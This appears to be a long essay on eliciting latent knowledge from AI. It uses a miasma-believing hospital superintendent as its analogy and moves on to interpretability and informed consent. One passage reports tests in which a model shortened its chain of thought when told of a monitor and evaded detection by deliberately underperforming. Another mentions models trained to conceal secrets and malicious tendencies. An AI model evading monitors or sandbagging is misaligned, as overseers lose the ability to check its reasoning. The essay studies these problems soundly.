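This is a sensible way to divide up the work, and Christiano and colleagues also think narrow elicitation has a good chance of being enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They compare a good future to the diamond in the vault. If AI keeps people safe and gives them room to grow wiser, their later selves can deal with the hard questions. If it is ever a borderline question whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

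The argument works better in the ward than one might expect. He can ask "Will there be fever here next week if I only open the windows?" without using a failed concept, and a narrow reporter can answer that the chance is 60%. If he asks the same about having everyone wash their hands, it can answer 6%. He could choose handwashing based on those figures and still believe in miasma for the rest of his life. This suits ARC's arrangement, in which an AI proposes plans and people judge the predicted results.

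But the superintendent isn't judging the AI's plans. He asks about the miasma because he thinks he knows what to do about it, so he has no reason to ask what will happen if he airs the ward. A narrow reporter that answers only what he asks will let him go ahead with his plan. The safety argument works only if somebody asks about outcomes, and people with a failed concept are often sure they don't need to.

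A borderline case can also arise when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose one of the nurses carries the microbes in her throat but feels well. He would call her healthy, while someone who knew about microbes might hesitate. Nothing unusual has happened in the ward, and carriers may have worked there since it opened. He could avoid the ambiguity by asking whether her patients will fall ill, but he would only think to ask if he already suspected her.

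Chance may be the most awkward case for ARC's argument. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. They would let the AI call this answer random, since a person who didn't know about the machines wouldn't expect further explanation. But if the machines had made Bob say "Paris" when she asked for the capital of France, saying that he had learned it at school would be plainly wrong, because that explanation is a claim about how his brain works.

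Suppose the superintendent thinks that bad air puts the whole ward at risk and that who catches the fever is a matter of luck. He asks why the woman in the seventh bed fell ill and the woman in the eighth didn't. The AI knows that a nurse came to the seventh bed straight from a fever patient and washed before going to the eighth. By ARC's standard, the AI could apparently answer "chance", because he has no better explanation in mind, even though what it knows about the nurse would have led him to the basins.

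Christiano and colleagues allow in a footnote that in such cases it may be better for the AI to say that something beyond the user's understanding has happened, though they don't think the difference matters much. It would matter a great deal to the superintendent. If the AI told him it was chance, he would have no reason to keep looking, but if it told him there was a reason he didn't yet have the ideas to follow, he might ask for a lesson.

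### Why his labels can't supply the missing answer

The obvious repair is to give the reporter a third answer, "There is no such thing as miasma", and train it to use it. But the superintendent supplies the labels. Take 100 wards in the proportions of the earlier table, so that 50 of them smell and 60 are contaminated. He marks "yes" as correct in the 50 that smell and "no" in the rest. The reporters would then score as follows:

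| Reporter | Answers he marks correct |
|---|---|
| Human simulator | 100 of 100 |
| Direct translator | 70 of 100 |
| "There is no such thing as miasma" | 0 of 100 |

In the SmartVault, the direct translator could have tied. Here it loses, and the true answer loses by more. Removing the labels the labeler is unsure about wouldn't change the order, because he is sure of them all. A labeler who lacks the concept of a microbe can recognize "your concept fails" as an answer, but he has no grounds for marking it correct.

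ARC's ideas for better labels don't help much with this. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. In the ward, a nurse could cover the smell with vinegar and still label the ward as full of miasma. Her labels would teach the reporter to report miasma even when vinegar hides the smell, but they would still assume miasma exists, because she believes in it too. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their operator, who still thinks in human concepts. Another idea is to have AI assistants educate the labelers first, which would work for microbes but might take too many resources for things only the AI has worked out.

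Experts who already know that a concept fails could do the labeling. A modern bacteriologist, for example, would always mark "there is no such thing as miasma" as correct. Developers could collect many cases in which experts answer as if to people of earlier centuries who believed in miasma, phlogiston or caloric, and train a reporter on them. They would then hope that it also reports when one of our own concepts fails.

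This seems worth trying, but it runs into the original difficulty. One reporter might learn to report that a concept fails when it fails in the AI's model of the world, and another when modern experts think it fails. The two would give identical answers about miasma, phlogiston and every other concept people have already given up. They would differ only on concepts that experts still believe in but that fail in the AI's model, and no expert could label those correctly.

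### Interpretations that make the teacher right

Even if training could rule out human simulators and guarantee a reporter that translates from the predictor's variables, the reporter could still translate badly. Nothing in the predictor is labeled "miasma" or "diamond", so the reporter has to learn what each word stands for from the teacher's answers alone. Training will tend to produce an interpretation under which those answers are true.

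Such interpretations are easy to find. Around 1930 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic has some interpretation that makes all of them true. A large network gives training plenty of material to build one from. Suppose a predictor has a million internal features, each of which is on or off at random, and the teacher has labeled 30 cases "yes" or "no". The chance that a given feature matches all 30 labels is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, so probably none will. But a reporter can also combine features, for example by answering "yes" when exactly one of a pair is on. There are about 500 billion pairs, so the expected number that match all the labels is

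(5 × 10¹¹) / 2³⁰ ≈ 466

Each of these translations is meaningless, even though the teacher has been right on it 30 times out of 30. More labels would get rid of them, since with 60 labels the expected number falls below one millionth.

In the ward, more labels would also strengthen a wrong but meaningful interpretation. The AI's model surely has some feature that tracks the smell of decay. If training ties "miasma" to that feature, all of the superintendent's answers will be true under that interpretation, however many he gives. He would be delighted with this reporter, and if it could show him its dictionary, he might well agree that foul air is what he means. But he had both the smell and the cause of the fever in mind, and his labels identify only the smell.

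Some critics of ARC's approach conclude that training should take into account how the network works as well as the teacher's answers. They would train the reporter with specialists in interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do, and follow each of the network's concepts from when it first appears in training. That might stop a reporter from inventing a dictionary. If a feature appeared while the network was learning about drains, for example, a specialist could see that it tracks the smell of drains. Christiano and colleagues see less difference between the approaches, because when a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's insides, the specialists also have to choose between many possible readings, and a reporter can make up the structure they are looking for.

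The same critics suggest a test for answers that depend on a concept the user would revise if he knew more. The AI would work out the answer under each revision he might make. If the answers all agree, it would give that answer, and otherwise it would add a warning that the answer leaves out something beyond his present understanding. "Is this knife clean?" would get a warning if someone had only wiped the knife, but not if someone had scrubbed and boiled it. "Is there miasma in the ward?" would get a warning whenever there are microbes, because the answer is yes if he comes to use the word for the cause of the fever and no if he drops the word.

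This is the closest thing in the debate to a report that the concept has failed. However, it needs a list of the revisions he might make, and someone has to include "he gives the concept up" in that list. An AI used this way would also issue many warnings if it knew much more than its users, and people tend to stop reading warnings they see all day.

### How far can a reporter extend a concept?

People also dispute whether any algorithm could learn a human concept from easy cases and safely apply it to hard ones. Such an algorithm, called an automated ontology identifier, would be guaranteed never to say "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to correctly say "yes" in at least one case that people had not labeled. One could then add its new answers to the labeled cases and run it again, perhaps with a different predictor. If it kept finding new cases, it would eventually answer every question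 of that type, including ones about situations so strange that people would have to decide what they wanted the concept to cover.

That decision depends on people's values. If a machine turned a diamond into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, the result would be as good as the original. A dog mirrored the same way would look healthy but then starve, because its body could no longer use ordinary food. To accept the diamond and reject the dog, an algorithm would need information about what people want from each, but its training data contained only plain factual answers. The argument's proposers conclude that such an algorithm probably can't exist, though they don't claim to have a formal proof.

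Several people objected to repeating the algorithm because another run can't create information. Anything it learns in the hundredth round must already have been implicit in the first set of labels. Real guarantees are also imperfect. If each round independently has a 99% chance of adding no false answers, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without an error is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Others replied that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, and that a cautious AI could stick to plans that keep the diamond clearly safe. The proposers answered that knowing which cases are strange already takes some knowledge of people's values, as the mirrored dog shows.

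The objection about "ambiguous" seems right for diamonds, where many cases are clear, but it doesn't work for miasma. Both sides assume that the question has a true answer in every case, or at least in most of them. Taken literally, "Is there miasma here?" has the answer "no" everywhere, so the superintendent would be wrong in all his easy cases, where he was surest of a "yes". A reporter that always answered "no" would satisfy the safety guarantee, but no reporter could satisfy the other guarantee, because there is no further case in which "yes" is correct.

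### Reading knowledge out of current models

Experiments on eliciting hidden knowledge have made progress on an easier problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. The researchers then tested ways for another AI to discover the secret, and one of the more effective was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue. These secrets were easy to express in human concepts because people had chosen them and trained them in.

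In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked inside models for concepts that the models were ready to put into words. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents its current state as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change to h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later on, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer, which they call the Jacobian lens. To read a state, they compute

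softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's own table for turning its final state into scores for words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest scores are the ones that this state generally disposes the model to say, now or later.

The lens often picked up things the model hadn't written. It showed that a model had noticed a bug in some code and recognized suspicious search results as an attempt to hijack it. In a model trained to write malicious code, it picked up "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it picked up "fake", and when the researchers suppressed such representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. When the researchers suppressed all the representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

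This is encouraging for the SmartVault, since a word like "fake" is what the owner would want to see. But the lens can only return entries from the model's vocabulary, so everything it finds can already be expressed in human language. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it misses many concepts that take more than one entry to express, though they have extensions for some longer phrases. They also find that most of the model's internal features lie outside the part the lens reads. Some of those features might stand for concepts that people lack, but many probably don't. According to Anthropic, where the work was done, the part the lens reads plays no role in most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

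A list of words also doesn't make a statement. If an engineer pointed the lens at the superintendent's AI and saw "miasma", the AI might be thinking about the superintendent's theory, preparing to agree with him, or preparing to tell him that he is wrong. The engineer could tell which if "bacteria" appeared further down the list, but that word would mean nothing to the superintendent.

Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, which is what it writes for itself while working on a problem. This has become harder with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Its safety documentation, quoted by Gizmodo, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. In one test, telling the model about a monitor made it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model controls its written reasoning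 better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes avoided detection in adversarial tests by deliberately underperforming.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitor, and that Astra was less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules in its broader alignment evaluations. It also found no sign that the model hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and takes this to mean that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These results are reassuring about how the model behaves, but the monitors still missed conduct like deliberate underperformance, which any reader would have understood if the model had written it down. We therefore can't expect such monitors to catch an idea that their readers have no words for.

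## What the user's agreement is worth after a simplified explanation

Suppose the AI has told the superintendent that miasma doesn't exist, that the attendants' hands carry the sickness, and that everyone should wash before touching a patient. He hasn't understood all of this, but he trusts the AI and says "go ahead".

The user's agreement may not settle which act he means, since he came in wanting the miasma cleared. If he means the washing, he has agreed to something definite. He knows what a basin is and who will have to use it, and he can call it off tomorrow. He hasn't agreed to boil the water, put patients in separate rooms, or use chlorine instead of soap. He also hasn't agreed to whatever the AI thinks will stop the fever, even though "stop whatever is making them ill" was the best reading of his request once the miasma was set aside.

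He may also have agreed to less than the AI thinks, if by "washing" he means rinsing until the smell goes. The AI can prevent this misunderstanding by specifying that he should wash with soap before every patient, whether or not his hands smell.

### Five ways to act on "go ahead"

The AI could air the ward, put in basins, ask him again, teach him about microbes first, or decline. The table uses the earlier figures of 60% and 6% as the weekly chance of fever.

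| What the AI does | Chance of fever per week | How easily he can reverse it | What he can judge for himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airs the ward, as he first asked | 60% | He closes the windows | The smell has gone, so he thinks it worked |
| Puts in basins | 6% | He removes the basins | Fewer fevers, within weeks |
| Asks which he means | 60% until he answers | Nothing to reverse | Whether the AI has understood him |
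| Teaches him first | 60% until the lessons end | Nothing to reverse | Fewer fevers afterwards, and the reason |
| Declines | 60% | He asks again | Nothing new |

Asking takes a minute while he is in the room, so the AI should nearly always do it. Teaching him before the nurses start washing puts patients at risk, and he can study while they wash. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one week with fever during two weeks of lessons is 84% without washing (1 − 0.4²) and 12% with it (1 − 0.94²). Declining leaves the patients as they were, and he will probably open the windows himself.

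The ranking would change if he wanted the whole wing pulled down because he believes miasma has soaked into the walls. Nobody can undo the demolition, and waiting a month would do little harm if the nurses are washing. He would also learn nothing from the result, since moving the patients out might reduce the fever even if the walls stayed up. The AI should teach him first, and decline if he won't wait. A simplified explanation is enough for the basins mainly because he can take them away again.

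He can also find out fairly quickly whether the basins work. The chance of four weeks without fever is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, if washing does nothing, and 0.94⁴, or about 78%, if it does what the AI predicts. Seeing four such weeks would therefore multiply the odds in favor of washing by about 30. If he first gave the AI's claim a 10% chance of being true, he would now give it about 77%.

But this only works if he changes one thing at a time. If he opens the windows on the same night, he can attribute any improvement to the air. He could have the nurses wash in one ward and only open the windows in another. That would be a decent experiment, but it would leave the second ward's patients exposed, and they would probably assume that their doctor had chosen fresh air because it was best for them.

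### When patients take a trial for treatment

Medical researchers have studied that assumption for more than forty years. In ordinary care, a doctor chooses the treatment she thinks will suit the patient. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random, one of the options may be a placebo, and often neither doctor nor patient knows who got what. Many participants still presuppose that someone chose their treatment to benefit them. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues named this the therapeutic misconception in 1982, according to Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*.

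Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* describes Appelbaum's interview with a college-educated woman of 25 in a trial of two drugs and a placebo. She explained without prompting that the trial assigned people at random. Asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She then defined "random" correctly, wondered whether the trial was really using it, and decided that it wasn't. She could define the word but couldn't apply the concept to her own case. An AI that asked the superintendent to define "microbe" could likewise mistake a correct definition for understanding.

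In 1987, Appelbaum and colleagues reported on 88 people in psychiatric studies. Sixty percent didn't know that assignment was random, 44% didn't realize they might get a placebo, and 40% expected their clinical needs to decide the assignment. Some researchers replied that psychiatric patients were bound to be confused. Appelbaum's group then interviewed 225 people in 44 trials, most of them nonpsychiatric. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (Dunn, Palmer and colleagues, 2006) reports that 31% were wrong about how far the trial would tailor treatment to them, 51% had unreasonable beliefs about the benefit, and 62% made at least one of these mistakes.

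The true rate of therapeutic misconception is disputed. Scott Kim, a psychiatrist quoted in Relias Media's *Therapeutic misconception not well understood*, found that most participants hoped to benefit but understood randomisation perfectly well, and he thinks experts often misread what patients tell them. Appelbaum answered in *How not to test the prevalence of therapeutic misconception* (2016) that dozens of studies had confirmed the problem, many with rates near or above 50%.

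In *Reassessing the measurement and presence of therapeutic misconception*, Abernethy, Campbell and colleagues (2021) asked 98 patients in early trials whether the trial was mostly meant to help research or to help them, and then what they had taken the question to mean. Some thought it was about their own reasons for joining. Only 12% definitely had the misconception, against 68% in a similar group the team had studied before. Another 24 patients were unclear about the questions, but even if all of them had the misconception, the rate would be 37%. So the older figures are probably too high, though the problem is still common. The AI could misread the superintendent's answers in the same way. If it asks whether he sees why the nurses must wash, his "yes" may only mean that he agrees they must.

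### Twelve minutes of explanation

*Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) tested an explanation designed to correct the mistake. Patients with heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression considered a made-up trial for their own condition. They were randomly assigned either to see an ordinary consent presentation (80 patients) or to watch 12 minutes of narrated slides about how trials work first (74 patients). The slides explained that the researchers don't know which treatment is better, why people have to be assigned by chance, why the trial limits doses and extra medicines, and why nobody may know who is getting which treatment. They also stressed that these features serve the science, not the patients' care. This is close to Chi's advice to teach the category before the topic.

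On a scale from 10 to 50, where lower is better, the group that saw the slides averaged 24.9 and the other group 30.9. The six-point difference (95% confidence interval 2 to 10) is like getting two or three more of the ten questions right. It probably overstates the effect somewhat, because 43% of the slides group had a college degree, against 31% of the others, and educated people do better on the scale anyway. The paper's abstract gives 26.4 for the slides group, perhaps after an adjustment for education. That would make the difference 4.5 points, just under the five the researchers had counted as meaningful.

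About 52% of those who saw the slides said they would join the trial, against 56% of the rest. Psychiatric News reports this as no effect on willingness, which is too strong. With so few people, the slides could have lowered willingness by as much as 20 percentage points or raised it by as much as 12. Also, nobody was joining a real trial. Still, those who said yes and those who said no had almost identical misconception scores (27.9 and 27.8), so understanding the trial better doesn't seem to have pushed them strongly either way.

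The results are encouraging for the superintendent's lessons, since 12 minutes is a short time. But the slides group still scored well above the minimum of 10, and these patients had heard of chance and lotteries all their lives.

Ordinary consent procedures do less well. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could leave at any time, but only 52% understood randomisation and 55% could name at least one risk. Understanding hadn't improved in thirty years. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies with stricter criteria, and the share who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. In one of those studies, 51% of patients rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored at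 that level on a test. A user's confidence that he has understood is therefore poor evidence that he has.

### Does consent require grasping the reason?

On what philosophers call the standard view, consent is valid only if the person understands what the researcher must disclose, including the study's purpose and methods. By this standard, many trials have gone ahead without valid consent. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, point out that hardly anyone acts as if this were true. They describe a panel of experts who agreed on the facts a person must understand before donating samples to a biobank. The experts then learned that a third of potential donors still didn't understand all of these facts after a second try. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel was unwilling to turn away donors who didn't understand them.

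If the standard view were applied strictly in the ward, the superintendent couldn't authorise washing until he knew why it works. But then he couldn't authorise opening the windows either, because his reason for that is false. Nobody in Vienna in 1847, including Semmelweis, could have agreed to the chlorine. Defenders of the view can reply that it requires only adequate understanding, such as a rough idea of the main risks. That is more reasonable, but it no longer requires the superintendent to understand why washing works.

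The rival position is that the user only needs to understand what bears on his decision. He can already understand what each remedy would do about the fever and what its drawbacks are, and his choice tonight doesn't depend on how microbes divide. But he sometimes needs the missing concept to see what is relevant, as with the trace of contamination on one thumb. The AI then has to judge relevance for him, and he can't check its judgment.

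*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes Horng and Grady's distinction between a misconception and a misestimate. They hold that a misconception always matters ethically, while a misestimate matters according to its size and the person's circumstances. For example, a professional violinist has more reason than most people to worry about a drug that can damage the nerves in the fingertips. In the ward, however, the misestimate matters more. If the superintendent thinks the contamination is a poison, he has the wrong category but will still choose the basins. If he has the category right but thinks the water carries one fever in a hundred instead of one in ten, he may never boil it.

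Millum and Bromwich reject the assumption behind both positions, that people have to be told things because they have to understand them. In an example adapted from theirs, two AIs each tell the superintendent about hands and say that there may be other dangers they don't know of. Neither mentions water. The first AI doesn't know that water matters, but the second does. The superintendent understands the same things in both cases, but his permission seems valid only in the first, because the second AI has controlled his decision by withholding information.

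On their own view, whoever asks for permission must therefore disclose whatever they know to be relevant and the other person would reasonably expect to hear. The person consenting needs to understand much less: that he is giving permission, how to give or refuse it, and what he is permitting. This explains why it is wrong for an AI to say "certainly" when the superintendent asks it to clear the miasma and then quietly put in basins, since the permission he gave doesn't cover basins.

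The more an AI knows, the more this view demands of it. Reading the user a page about streptococci wouldn't count as disclosure. Bromwich (2014) observes in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* that unclear disclosure can control people as well as silence can. But the AI can disclose the consequences in words he already uses. It can tell him that one fever in ten comes from the water, that the reason takes an evening to explain, and that he can hear the explanation whenever he likes.

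This requirement is so weak that a superintendent who believes the basins soak up miasma could give valid permission for them. That is tolerable for basins but much less so for pulling down a wing, so the AI should want more from him than valid permission.

What he understands may matter less if the plan is good for him anyway. Sreenivasan says in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007) that the standard view mistakes an ideal for a minimum. He had argued earlier that a person can validly join a trial without grasping its risks and benefits, if the researchers have informed her properly and independent reviewers have found that the trial is in her medical interests even if nobody else gains from it. Bromwich replies that almost no trials qualify, because the extra scans and blood tests carry risks and do nothing for the patient. Washing may well qualify, since it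 has small drawbacks and large benefits. But the ward has no independent review, because only the AI that recommends the basins is in a position to say that they are a good idea.

Sreenivasan also suggested treating an ignorant "yes" the same as an ignorant "no". Bromwich thinks they differ because someone who refuses in ignorance only misses a benefit, while someone who consents in ignorance lets others do to her what would otherwise violate her rights. This is convincing for a patient deciding about her own body. But the superintendent decides for other people, and if he refuses the basins in ignorance, they catch the fever. This gives the AI a reason to keep raising the subject, though not to overrule him.

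### Leaving it to a later self

He can't yet judge microbes, but next month, after the lessons, he may be able to. Christiano and colleagues build a proposal on this idea in an appendix to ARC's report. They call it indirect normativity, meaning that people don't state the AI's goal outright but define it through what someone would eventually conclude. In the ward it would go roughly like this:

1. Tonight the superintendent compares the people he might be tomorrow and picks the one he would most trust to decide for him. He uses only things he can already judge, such as whether that person is safe, fed and rested.
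2. That person picks the next in the same way, and so on through many steps, with each one able to learn a little more.
3. The AI predicts how much the last person in the chain would like each action open to it tonight, and takes the one he would like best.

None of these later people exists yet, so the AI has to predict what each would say. Christiano and colleagues don't think it has to predict their opinions in any detail. Nearly all of them will want to have stayed alive and kept their options open, so the AI can concentrate on that. It can predict that the superintendent would rather still have the wing without knowing what he will think of germ theory in ten years. The proposal assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy and that they don't mind if the AI otherwise mostly waits for them to work out what is good.

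The objection is that the AI teaches the lessons. Suppose there are two possible versions of tomorrow's superintendent, one who has had a lesson about hands and one who has had a lesson about hands and water. Both are safe, fed and rested, so tonight's superintendent has no reason to prefer either. If he picks the first, that version will probably trust one who knows still more about hands, and the chain may never reach a version who has learned about the well. A random error at one step might cancel out later, but this choice affects who judges the later steps. The safeguards against steering, such as comparing him with versions of himself who had other lessons, would help if the AI could predict those versions reliably.

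A user's later approval also can't supply the permission the AI lacked at the time. If the AI installs the basins behind the superintendent's back, and he is glad of them once he learns about microbes, that shows the AI chose well, not that he had agreed. Nor can the AI count on his being glad, because learning more can also make people withdraw their trust. According to Psychiatric News, Appelbaum warns that people become angry when they discover that they got a placebo or that their treatment was chosen at random. Some have sued, and he says that such patients never join a trial again.

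Christiano and colleagues let each person in the chain name someone other than his future self. The superintendent could name a doctor in another city who learned about microbes through her own microscope, and ask her next month whether the basins were a good idea and what the AI left out. She would be a better judge than his future self, taught by the AI. But if only AIs have worked out the concept, anyone he names will have learned it from an AI, and he will have to rely on results he can count himself.
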